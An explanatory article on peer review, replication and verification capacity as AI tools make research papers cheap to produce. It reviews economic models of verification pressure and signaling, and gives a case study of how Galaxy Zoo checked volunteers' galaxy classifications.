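# Checking Research Claims When AI Lets Millions of Amateurs Produce Them

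## How research claims are checked and what AI has changed

Researchers publish their results mainly in papers, and other researchers then decide how much to believe them. Each paper makes one or more research claims, which are statements offered as new knowledge, such as a theorem, a measurement, a causal finding, or a design said to work. Verification, or checking, is independent work that establishes whether a claim is right. Researchers who write papers also do most of the checking of each other's claims, and journals mostly do not pay them for it.

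AI tools have made papers much easier to write. A chatbot can produce a professional-looking paper in minutes, for a professor or for an amateur (someone who makes research claims without professional training or a research post in the field). Checking has also become easier in some places, but much less evenly.

### From submission to use

Before a new claim is generally accepted, it passes through several filters, which are rules or procedures that decide which claims get attention, checking or publication. For many papers, the first filter is the light moderation at a preprint server, a public archive that posts papers without peer review. Peer review is the assessment of a submitted paper by other specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. The best-known preprint server is arXiv, which Paul Ginsparg built in 1991. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is in the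 right subject area and looks like scholarly work, but arXiv does not ask them to follow the argument. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's own description of the job, gives a typical day as about ten papers in about ten minutes.

They can tell in a minute whether the author knows the field. In a conversation with Singh (2025), an ethnographer who studies AI in scientific work, Ginsparg called this "career review". It relied on a costly signal, a feature that indicates quality because weak authors find it harder to produce than strong ones do. Competent technical prose used to be such a signal, but anyone can now produce it with a language model. Ginsparg said that the problems in some of these papers aren't visible until a reader tries to follow the logic.

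A paper submitted to a journal goes to staff and then to an editor. BioMed Central's *Editorial process after submission* describes initial checks on authorship, competing interests, ethics approval and plagiarism, after which an editor who works in the field decides whether to look for reviewers. At *Nature*, in-house editors make that decision. Its editor in chief, Skipper (2021), wrote in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that they weigh novelty, the soundness of the conclusions and how well the evidence supports them, and drop papers whose claims lack robust support. But editors can only work from what the authors supply, so invented data that fit the conclusion will look like support.

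Two or three outside specialists then review the paper. PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers*, for example, ask whether the results are new, whether the experiments and statistics meet a high technical standard, whether the data support the conclusions, and whether the work meets ethical rules. The reviewers advise an editor, who makes the decision. A good reviewer can tell whether the method described could support the conclusion, but it is much harder to judge whether the authors carried out that method correctly. As *(Errors in statistical tests)3* pointed out for epidemiology, reviewers seldom have the data or the analysis code, and would not have time to go through them anyway.

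Peer reviewers often miss even errors that are visible in the paper. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in each of three trial reports and sent the reports to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the nine on average. In other controlled trials, reviewers also caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, according to the summary in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and training helped little.

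Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. In each experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance with the other (recounted in Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three-quarters of the first's choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not hugely better. The experiments measured how far reviewers agree, which doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

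The formal process ends when a journal accepts a paper, but some claims later go through replication, in which independent researchers test the same question on new evidence. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team replicated 274 positive claims from 164 papers that journals had published between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when counted by paper. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

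That does not make half of those papers wrong. A replication can miss a real effect, or differ from the original study in some way that nobody thought important. The team had also picked only positive results, which favours original studies that overestimated the effect. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of scoring a success. The study does show that a great deal remained to be found out after publication in a well-known journal.

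The slowest check happens when other researchers build on a theorem, method or material and eventually run into problems if it is false. This works only for claims that someone builds on, and journals seldom record the outcome. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they retract at most a few papers in every thousand.

### Right and publishable

Peer review certifies different things at different venues. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) separates two jobs that reviewers often combine: screening for validity (is the result plausible, replicable, not fraudulent?) and screening for importance to the field. PLOS ONE asks its reviewers to judge only validity, while *Nature* asks for both. Neither journal tries to establish that each claim is right, which would mean redoing much of the work. Realistically, according to *What Can Natural Language Processing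 Do for Peer Review?* (2024), reviewers should at least keep out papers with obvious flaws.

The verification cost of a claim is the expert time, computing or laboratory work that one decisive check requires. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) divides the raw cost of a check by a number between 0 and 1 for how conclusive the evidence is, so a ten-hour check that settles a quarter of the matter counts as forty hours. A long mathematical proof may take months to check, but the check comes close to settling the matter. A simulation may take an afternoon to rerun and settle very little if the simulator leaves out the mechanism that counts. The decisive check with the lowest verification cost is probably a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer program can check every step.

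The usual conference review takes much less effort than this. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that three reviewers spend two hours each, or six expert hours per paper. Most of a field's verification capacity, the total checking it can do in a given time, goes to reviews of this kind, which are used to decide what to publish and are only partly a test of what is true.

### Where the extra papers come from

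Sources of the new volume of papers include amateurs using AI, professional researchers using AI to write more papers, and paper mills, which are businesses that mass-produce fabricated or formulaic papers and sell authorship of them. A mill's paper can carry the name of a real researcher and university, so it may be counted as professional work. Most published totals do not distinguish the three sources.

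The evidence is clearest for professionals. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who started drafting with language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. They had to infer who was using the tools, so this is an association and not a clean causal estimate. They also found that complex writing, which used to go with better papers, had become a sign of weaker ones.

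Ginsparg gives the most direct testimony about amateurs. He told Singh that arXiv's rejection rate had climbed since 2023 and that the surge came primarily from new submitters. On a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise "my new theory of the universe", and in under five minutes it had produced an abstract, a formatted paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. But a new submitter may be a first-year doctoral student rather than an amateur, and Ginsparg attributed some of the surge to people padding their CVs.

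Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, tried to see who was behind the growth in mathematics, where arXiv submissions rose by a third between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. They counted authors with at least five submissions in the period and looked up how active each had been in the same months of the two previous years:

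| Authors with five or more submissions | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No submissions in the two earlier periods | 90 | 267 |
| One or two | 228 | 429 |
| Three or more | 916 | 1,545 |
| All | 1,234 | 2,241 |

The group with no recent record nearly tripled, but it made up only about 18% of the added high-output authors. About 62% already had three or more recent submissions. The panel tracks authors by name, so someone who changed the spelling of their name counts as new, as does someone who had previously published in physics.

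Affiliations can't be used to identify amateurs on arXiv, because the field is optional. Authors filled it in for 702 of the 42,236 mathematics submissions in 2026, and four of those entries described the author as independent or unaffiliated.

These figures show at most that people without a recent record produce a growing minority of the heavy output in mathematics, and that an unknown part of that minority comes from amateurs. Amateurs may be more common among people who posted only one paper and among submissions that moderators rejected, but the counts include neither group, and rejected submissions never reach the public lists. If Ginsparg is right about who drives the rejections, amateurs affect the moderators more than the posted record.

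### How an unchanged filter gets less reliable

If a filter passes 80% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones, the reliability of the claims that pass depends on the base rate, which is the share of submitted claims that are right. These percentages are only illustrative. In trials, reviewers missed about seven in ten planted errors, but finding one error can be enough to get a paper rejected, so those results can't be converted into a pass rate.

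Suppose a check passes 80% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones. If 1,000 claims arrive and 10% are right, 80 right claims and 45 wrong ones pass, so 64% of the accepted claims are right. If AI makes claims so easy to produce that 10,000 arrive, and only 2% are right, 160 right claims and 490 wrong ones pass. Only about 25% of the accepted claims are then right, even though the check itself has not changed.

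This filter passes 80% of right claims and 5% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 16, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, or 64%, while odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49, or about 25%. To reach 64% with a base rate of 2%, the filter would have to pass only about 0.9% of wrong claims while still passing 80% of right ones.

More claims do not by themselves lower the share of passing claims that are right. If 10,000 claims arrive and 10% are still right, 800 right and 450 wrong ones pass, so 64% of the output is right, as before. That share falls when a smaller fraction of the incoming claims are right. Even then, twice as many right claims got through in the example (160 against 80). Someone with an easy way to tell right claims from wrong ones afterwards would be better off than before, while someone who relies on the filter alone is worse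 off. The arithmetic does not show whether AI has lowered the base rate, in general or among amateurs. The base rate could rise if the tools help people find true results as readily as they help them write up false ones.

### How a fixed number of checkers gets stretched

When people do the checking, the filter's pass rates don't stay the same however many claims arrive, as the example assumed. Nee and colleagues point out that if researchers produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the average checking time per manuscript falls roughly as 1/*k*. With ten times as many manuscripts, each would get about a tenth of the time.

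A field could instead keep its checks thorough and do fewer of them. You et al. model this case with a ratio they call verification pressure. They multiply the rate at which claims arrive by the effective resources needed to check one, then divide by the field's checking capacity. The field can check every claim if the ratio is 1 or less. At 10, it can check one claim in ten, and reviewers judge the rest on appearances.

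Less thorough checking can do as much harm as a falling base rate, even if the quality of submissions stays the same. For example, with the same 10,000 claims and 10% base rate, hurried reviewers might pass 60% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones (these figures are also invented). Then 600 right and 1,800 wrong claims would pass, so 25% of the accepted claims would be right.

| Case | Claims | Base rate | Pass rate, right / wrong | Right passed | Wrong passed | Share right |
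|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 80% / 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| More claims, same mix | 10,000 | 10% | 80% / 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| More claims, worse mix | 10,000 | 2% | 80% / 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| More claims, thinner checking | 10,000 | 10% | 60% / 20% | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |

The last two cases look identical to a reader but need different remedies. Adding reviewers would fix the less thorough checking, but it would do much less about the worse mix of claims unless it also made each check more accurate than it was originally.

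The number of checkers can grow. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that when submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled, to nearly 29,000 for 2026, the organisers tripled the committee that oversees reviewing to 28,000 members. But the added people may be less accurate reviewers. In the mathematical model in *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025), editors under pressure either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones, and reviews get noisier in both cases.

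Noisier reviews then attract more submissions. In the model, an author submits to an elite journal when the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of submitting, so if publication is worth five times the cost, any chance above 20% is enough. Random errors in the reviews raise some weaker papers' chances above that threshold. Their authors thought less of them and would otherwise have sent them elsewhere, so in this model less thorough reviewing also lowers the average quality of submissions. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this cycle would continue until every author submits everything.

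### Four views of what to do

Pessimists such as You and colleagues expect that, unless verification capacity expands, claims will outrun it and venues will reward whatever looks good on superficial signals. Supporters of citizen science, in which volunteers from the public collect or classify material or solve problems for a project, reply that amateurs' work can be checked at scale if the task is designed for it. Others would give the checking to AI. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two strongest systems found between 61% and 81% of planted errors, though the weakest found almost none. Still others would do less sorting before publication. In 2017, PLOS ONE's *journal information* proposed publishing whatever reviewers judge technically sound and letting readers decide afterwards what matters.

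## The view that cheap claims overwhelm checking

People who hold this view expect AI to reduce the effort of producing claims much faster than the effort of checking them. They expect a backlog, and they also expect authors to change what they work on once they learn that nobody is checking. You et al. model this using verification pressure.

### Verification pressure

Verification pressure is the hours of checking that incoming claims need divided by the hours of checking that a field can do. If 1,000 claims arrive in a month, each needs 10 hours, and reviewers have 8,000 hours, the pressure is 10,000 divided by 8,000, or 1.25. Doubling only the number of claims would raise it to 2.5. If claims grew at the rate that Nee and colleagues found for mathematics on arXiv and the field's capacity stayed the same, the pressure would rise from 1.25 to about 1.67 in one year.

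When the pressure is above 1, You and colleagues assume that the share of claims a field checks is 1 divided by the pressure, so 80% at 1.25 and 40% at 2.5, and that the field picks those claims at random. Each paper that reviewers judge on appearances gets a score equal to its true worth plus an error.

The damage depends on how big the errors are compared with the real differences between papers. In a mature field, where each new method is only slightly better than the last, even small errors can exceed those differences. If *q* is the share checked and *r* is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true worth, the correlation between scores and true worth is 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*). With *r* = 5, which You and colleagues use to illustrate a mild case, the correlation falls from 0.91 at a pressure of 1.25 to 0.60 at 2.5.

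Those figures are probably too high, because the formula gives every paper a blend of a checked score and an unchecked one. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, as You and colleagues describe, (1 − *q*) shouldn't be squared, and the correlations are 0.71 and 0.50.

In the model, each researcher divides their effort between doing good science and making the paper look good, for example by polishing the prose or tuning a benchmark score. Since checking removes only the reward for appearance, working on appearance becomes more attractive as checking gets rarer. The table below uses the published formulas with invented reward values. The reward for additional scientific effort falls steadily from 2 per unit to 0, and effort on appearance earns 3 per unit on an unchecked paper.

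| Claims a month | Pressure | Share checked | Correlation of scores with true worth | Effort spent on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.91 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 40% | 0.60 | 10% |

If better writing tools raised the reward for looks from 3 to 4, researchers at a pressure of 2.5 would stop putting any effort into science. You et al. call this collapse a mathematical inevitability if checking capacity stays fixed while claims and the tools for faking quality grow exponentially. But a growing volume of claims can't cause it alone. With a reward for looks of only 1.5 per unit, researchers would still put a quarter of their effort into science even if nobody checked anything. The collapse is therefore inevitable only if AI keeps making weak work look better. Kusumegi et al. found that complex writing now goes with weaker papers, which suggests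 that some of this is happening, although readers who notice the reversal can stop being impressed by complex prose.

You and colleagues conclude that a prestigious journal can look healthy after its authors' incentives have already gone bad, because the condition for collapse doesn't depend on the journal's reputation or on how noisy its decisions are today. They say that a field whose scores track the truth for a long time despite high pressure and large errors would count against their model. They describe how a venue could measure its own pressure, but their numbers are illustrative, so they propose a mechanism without showing that any particular field is in trouble.

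### Checking that follows reputation

Editors don't choose at random which papers to check, and neither do the readers in Kuhle's (2026) model in *AI-Augmented Research*, who check a paper only when it is worth their time. Each author has a reputation, defined as the probability that their paper is right. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or check it and use it only if it is right.

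Suppose using a right result is worth 1, using a wrong one is worth −2, and checking a result takes effort worth 0.2. Readers should then check authors with reputations between 20% and 90%, ignore anyone below that range and trust anyone above it. If checking takes effort worth 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. At about 0.67 the range disappears, and readers trust everyone with a reputation above 67% and ignore everyone else.

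When papers are easier to write, more of them compete for the same reading time, so a reader who stops to check one gives up more by not reading the others. In Kuhle's model, readers therefore ignore newcomers, even those with correct proofs, and miss established authors' mistakes because they don't check their work.

Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) as evidence that referees already rely on reputation. The experiment sent referees the same paper with different author information. Of the referees who saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% wanted to reject it. The share rose to 48% among those who saw no name, and to 65% among those who saw only a junior co-author's. The experiment doesn't show that a surge in papers makes referees rely more on reputation, but it makes Kuhle's assumption about how readers ration their attention more believable.

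### Effort as a signal

When an author has no reputation, a busy reader has to go by something visible in the work. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained when such signs can be reliable. He considered an employer who can't tell before hiring how productive an applicant is, but can see how much education they have.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and education doesn't change this. The less productive workers find education harder, so *y* units of it cost them *y*, but cost the more productive workers only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would end up with 0.5 after getting 1.5 units and 1 after getting none, so does better without education. A more productive worker would end up with 1.25 with the education and 1 without it,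 so does better by getting it. The employer's assumption that educated workers are more productive therefore turns out to be right. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

This works only if the signal costs less for the more productive workers, which Spence called his critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would face the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

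A signal can still work after it becomes easier to produce. If a tool cut the effort of education tenfold for both groups, everyone would clear the old threshold of 1.5, but the employer could raise it to 15 and get the same sorting, with each worker making the same effort as before. The signal would be useless only if the tool did all the studying, so that both groups made the same effort. By analogy, a journal whose authors all have AI could ask for papers that are ten times more impressive.

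### A journal that cannot see quality

Asking for more impressive papers creates a problem because someone has to review them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal with this problem. The model keeps the number of researchers fixed, so any harm in it must have a cause other than a growing number of authors.

| | What they know | What they choose | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
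| Researchers | How good their own project is | How ambitious a paper to produce | Verified value from their paper, minus the cost of producing it |
| Editor | How ambitious each paper is, but not how good | How deeply reviewers examine papers of each level of ambition | The most verified knowledge from the available reviewer time |
| Reviewers | How much an average hour of reviewing contributes, but not which paper they will get | How many hours to offer | To contribute to science, minus the cost of their time |

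Achim calls a paper's level of ambition its "scope". Scope is visible and takes effort to produce. Greater scope makes a paper potentially more valuable but gives reviewers more to examine. Verified knowledge is the total scientific value that review is expected to establish.

The editor announces the policy in advance, and it works like a set of tracks, with more valuable scrutiny on the ambitious track. In this model, authors want scrutiny because review is how a good idea becomes accepted knowledge. This reasonably describes someone with a sound but unproven result, but it fits a paper mill badly, since the author of a fabricated paper would rather have no scrutiny.

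A weak author also wants the benefits of the ambitious track, and only the effort of producing an ambitious paper keeps them out. Suppose the track offers a weak author 3 more units of benefit but requires 4 more units of effort, measured on the same scale, so the author stays out. If AI halves the extra effort to 2 units, the author gains 1 unit by imitating a strong author. The weak author then switches, and the editor can't tell weak authors from strong ones.

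The editor can respond by raising the standard, as Spence's employer could, but that gives reviewers more work. Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap between the tracks, while still verifying something of value on the ambitious one, eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

The editor can also make the ambitious track less tempting by giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more. This wastes reviewers' time, because they would establish more knowledge by spending an extra hour on strong work than on weak work. If keeping the groups apart wastes too much of their time, the editor can put everyone on one track, where reviewers spend as much effort on weak work as on strong work.

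### Why verified knowledge can fall

Making papers easier to produce doesn't have to reduce knowledge at first, since some good papers become worth writing. Achim proves that this benefit runs out past some level of technology. By then everyone finds it worthwhile to submit, and the only limit on the editor that still matters is the temptation for weak authors to imitate strong ones. Any policy that deters imitation when papers take very little effort would also deter it when they take slightly more. The editor therefore loses options and gains none as papers get easier to produce, so even the best policy can't establish more knowledge from the same reviewer time than before.

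Reviewers then notice that their hours achieve less. Achim assumes that they volunteer time until the burden of another hour matches the average contribution of an hour, so they offer fewer hours, and verified knowledge falls again. Suppose the total burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, and verified knowledge rises with their square root. If worse use of reviewers' time would cut verified knowledge by 10% at the old number of hours, reviewers cut their hours by about 7%, and the total loss of verified knowledge is about 13%.

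Beyond a finite technological threshold, further falls in production costs never increase reviewer time or verified knowledge. Both plateau if the editor ends up treating all researchers alike. If there are several equilibria, the theorem applies to the one with the most reviewer time.

Each further fall in costs makes things worse if keeping weak authors out of the stronger tracks still leaves the editor worse off. Achim gives a sufficient condition for this to continue indefinitely. Quality has to scale the value of a successful check without changing the odds of success for a given level of scope and scrutiny. Better research also has to need less extra reviewer time for deeper scrutiny, and save more reviewer time when the editor asks for more scope and less scrutiny. The editor then always does better by keeping some authors on different tracks, and so always bears the loss from separating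 them.

If the editor can see quality directly, nobody can gain by imitating a better researcher, and making claims easier to produce does not reduce the time reviewers spend or the amount of verified knowledge. Reviewers therefore withdraw because the editor cannot see quality directly.

In the worked-out version of Achim's model, science loses good claims that nobody confirms, but review never passes a wrong claim because a bad idea never produces validating evidence. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that published claims become less reliable. Wrong claims that get through when reviewers are rushed are a separate problem, which You and colleagues come closer to modelling. Achim proves that the threshold exists but doesn't estimate where it is, so journals can't use the theorem to tell whether they have already passed it.

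### The same argument for the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about work in general in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people, and they model it as an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. More experienced experts judge faster but charge more, so verification can get more expensive even as it gets quicker.

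Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks cheaply, and people can afford to verify 50% of tasks, including all the ones AI can do. Better AI then adds useful output until it can do that whole 50%. If AI improves further and can do 70%, companies can use it for the last 20% but can't afford to verify the results. Catalini and colleagues think many will use it anyway, because each company gets the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

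They also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts, and AI is taking over those parts. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The same could happen in science if AI does the work that doctoral students now learn from, but employment figures for other occupations are weak evidence that it will.

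The claim that verification becomes the bottleneck is partly true by definition. When a machine can do a check, such as running a test on a piece of software, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. Under that definition, a computer that checks every step of a formal proof doesn't relieve the bottleneck. The remaining verification is human work, such as deciding whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. We can't tell from the general argument how much of this work a given kind of claim requires.

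### Whether checking gets cheaper too

In all of these models, the result can reverse if checking improves fast enough. Kuhle gives the most precise condition. If capacity stays fixed, readers check a wider range of authors if and only if the time needed per check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. If writing takes a tenth of the effort and checking a tenth of the time, readers check ten times as many papers but the same range of authors. If writing takes a tenth of the effort and checking a hundredth of the time, readers start reading newcomers again and go back to checking established authors.

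Achim's main result holds checking technology fixed, but he then shows that improving it can't reduce verified knowledge or reviewer time, and may raise both. Even You and colleagues, who sound the most pessimistic, don't think collapse is unavoidable. They want AI to raise checking capacity by running code, repeating experiments with different random seeds and looking for counterexamples. Catalini and colleagues favor tools that help experts see what an AI system did, but warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

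Reviewing capacity can also grow when more people join a field. *Science Utopia?* (2026) used language models to simulate researchers and found that adding researchers raised the number of submissions but barely changed the number of reviews per active reviewer. Growth in submissions from rejected papers being resubmitted affected reviewers very differently. New doctoral students are like the added researchers, since most of them will eventually review. Amateurs mostly don't review, so their papers add to the work of existing reviewers.

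Another simulation, *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), produces long backlogs and extreme rejection rates by editors, but these results depend heavily on the assumption that journals accept a fixed number of papers. Accepting more papers would clear much of the backlog but wouldn't add any checking, so the assumption matters more for authors' careers than for the reliability of what journals publish.

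### What reviewers respond to

Reviewers in Achim's model care about how much science their hours support. He cites a survey by Tite and Schroter (2007), in which reviewers gave a paper's expected contribution to its field as one of their main reasons for accepting an invitation to review. He also cites experiments in which payment and social incentives changed how people reviewed, so scientific value isn't the only motive.

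Reviewers often see a title and abstract before they agree to review a paper, so they can turn down one that looks weak without giving up reviewing. Achim leaves this option out, noting that it would add another allocation problem. Letting reviewers choose in this way could reduce the number who withdraw, or it could leave editors with nobody willing to review papers by unknown authors.

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that journals don't usually pay reviewers, so they can't raise pay when reviewers are scarce. The withdrawal in Achim's model may therefore be hard to reverse. His argument doesn't depend on it, though. If a conference required every author to review, its total reviewing hours might not fall, but even the best use of those hours would establish no more knowledge as papers became easier to produce.

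### What editors can see

The result depends more on the assumption that editors can't see quality. The editor in Achim's model sees only how ambitious a paper is. Real editors also see the author's record, methods and often data, and can ask a colleague for a quick opinion. Bergstrom and Gross argue that researchers also partly disclose how good they think their work is through their choice of journal.

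Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that editors could learn a lot by having twenty peers quickly sort short summaries of each paper before any full review. In their model, this process accepts papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% about 86% of the time, even if each quick sort is three times as noisy as a full review. But they haven't measured how noisy the quick sorts would be. Averaging twenty opinions also helps only if the readers don't all make the same mistake, and a summary polished by AI could mislead all of them.

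Achim's optimistic result assumes that authors can't manipulate early information, a condition that AI makes harder to meet. He cites Galdin and Silbert (2025), who found that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and made it harder for employers to identify stronger workers. A long record of sound work is harder to fake than a good cover letter, so the result probably applies better to established researchers than to newcomers. An amateur with a first paper has no such record, and relying more on records would bring back the problem that Kuhle describes.

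### Cheaper research as a benefit

Society can come out ahead even when verified knowledge falls, because AI can free time and money spent on research for other uses. Suppose a field produces verified knowledge worth 100 and spends 60 on producing papers and 10 on reviewing them, leaving a surplus of 30. If AI cuts spending on production to 20, and verified knowledge falls to 90 and spending on reviewing to 8, the surplus rises to 62. Achim makes this point himself and finds that total welfare can rise or fall.

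That total leaves out harm from people acting on wrong claims that nobody checked. If a mathematician wastes an afternoon on a false lemma, the savings from making papers easier to produce could easily outweigh the lost time. In medicine, authors get most of those savings, while a patient may get the wrong treatment.

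## The view that amateurs' work can be checked at scale: Galaxy Zoo and Foldit

In the pessimists' models, an amateur's paper is extra work for the same reviewers. Supporters of citizen science point to projects in which professional scientists designed the task so that checking could keep up with the volunteers. Galaxy Zoo and Foldit are two of the best documented. On the Galaxy Zoo website, many volunteers judge the shape of each galaxy and the organisers compare their answers. In Foldit, an online game about folding proteins, software scores every solution and laboratories test a few of the best.

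### Forty million votes on galaxies

By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had recorded nearly a million galaxies, and astronomers wanted to know which were spirals and which were ellipticals (smooth galaxies without arms). A person can often tell by looking, but one team that sorted galaxies by eye had classified 48,023, about 5% of the survey. Other astronomers sorted by colour, because spirals tend to be bluer, but that method misclassifies red spirals and blue ellipticals.

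In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) put 893,212 images online and invited the public to sort them. Visitors read a short tutorial and had to classify at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly. The site then showed them one random galaxy at a time, and they pressed one of six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, or star/don't know. More than 100,000 people made over 40 million classifications, an average of about 38 per galaxy.

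The team threw out the votes of 36 accounts that had voted repeatedly on the same few galaxies. For everyone else, it counted only the first vote on each galaxy. Together these steps removed about 4% of the data.

The team then gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the others. Everyone started with the same weight. The team calculated each answer's share of the vote, then set each volunteer's new weight to the average share of the answers they had chosen. Someone whose answers averaged 80% of the vote therefore counted twice as much as someone whose answers averaged 40%. The new weights changed the vote shares, so the team repeated the calculation until the weights settled.

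A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if at least 80% of the weighted votes gave it the same type, and the "superclean" sample if at least 95% did. When the three spiral buttons were counted as one answer, the clean sample held 319,474 galaxies, or 36% of the total. Weighting added some galaxies to the sample but rarely changed a galaxy's type.

Lintott and colleagues compared the clean sample with three catalogues that astronomers had made by eye.

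| Astronomers' catalogue | Galaxies also in the clean sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 48,023 galaxies, sorted into ellipticals and others | 19,649 | 91% on whether the galaxy is elliptical |
| 2,275 galaxies, each classified by three experts | 1,300 | Experts put 92% of the volunteers' ellipticals in the elliptical or near-elliptical classes (99% in the superclean sample) |
| 2,834 spirals | 2,498 | Volunteers also called 2,491 of them spirals, and 99.6% matched on the direction of the arms |

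In the last catalogue, ten galaxies had conflicting directions. The team looked at them again and found that the astronomer, who had classified the galaxies alone, was wrong about all ten.

The agreement rates cover only galaxies on which the volunteers agreed with each other, which made up 41% of the first catalogue and 57% of the second. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the volunteers did on the harder galaxies. Galaxy Zoo could leave those out, because an astronomer studying spirals doesn't need every spiral.

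### What repeated votes can fix

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each volunteer has a 70% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. With five volunteers, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with 39 volunteers, 99.6%. Because the volunteers' mistakes are independent, more than half of them are rarely wrong on the same question.

But suppose one image in ten is misleading, perhaps because the spiral arms are too faint to see, and each volunteer has only a 30% chance of classifying it correctly. For those images, adding more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

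| Votes per image | Majority right, ordinary images | Majority right, misleading images | Majority right, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 77% |
| 39 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 90% |

Even a million votes per image would leave the last figure at 90%. Nobody could identify the misleading images from the votes either, because about 70% of volunteers agree on an answer whether or not the image is misleading. Weighting the votes doesn't help, since it reduces the influence of the few people who spotted the faint arms. Lintott and colleagues warned that people can agree on a wrong classification, and that only comparison with an outside standard can reveal the error.

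Lintott and colleagues found a mild case of this in their own data. Volunteers classified 12,534 galaxies in the first catalogue as elliptical, and the astronomers disagreed about 1,676 of them. The team thinks most of those 1,676 have a visible disk, which makes astronomers reluctant to call them elliptical. The tutorial never mentioned disks, so all the volunteers lacked the same information.

Too few votes can also be a problem. *Overlap Zoo Beta* (2026), a trial project on pairs of overlapping galaxies, urges caution about its 765 classified pairs because each image had only four votes.

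### The mirror test

Seen from Earth, a spiral galaxy's arms wind either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the Universe has no preferred direction, the two directions should be about equally common. But the unweighted clean sample had 17,100 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise ones, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Michael Longo, who compiled the catalogue of 2,834 spirals, had already reported a similar excess and suggested that galaxies might line up along a special axis.

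In a companion paper with the same main title, *Galaxy Zoo*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) tested whether the volunteers had caused the excess of anticlockwise votes. They put 91,303 of the objects back on the site in black and white, and also as mirror images. Mirroring makes a clockwise galaxy look anticlockwise and vice versa, so if the excess were real, the mirrored galaxies should have shown an excess of clockwise votes.

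| Images | Average clockwise vote | Average anticlockwise vote | Clean clockwise galaxies | Clean anticlockwise galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, not mirrored | 5.5% | 6.0% | 839 | 923 |
| Mirrored | 5.6% | 5.9% | 864 | 905 |
| Galaxies that passed both times | | | 739 | 739 |

The excess stayed on the anticlockwise side, so it came from the volunteers or the website. (The galaxy counts come from a random sample, and the vote percentages are low because most galaxies are not clear spirals.)

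Anticlockwise galaxies picked up a few extra votes each, which pushed more of the borderline ones over the 80% cutoff. The volunteers weren't mislabelling clear spirals, which would have taken about 35 strangers all pressing the same wrong button. Land and colleagues corrected for the extra votes by lowering the cutoff for clockwise galaxies to 78%, which gave 18,467 clockwise and 18,471 anticlockwise. They couldn't tell whether people see anticlockwise patterns more easily or whether the site's design biased their votes.

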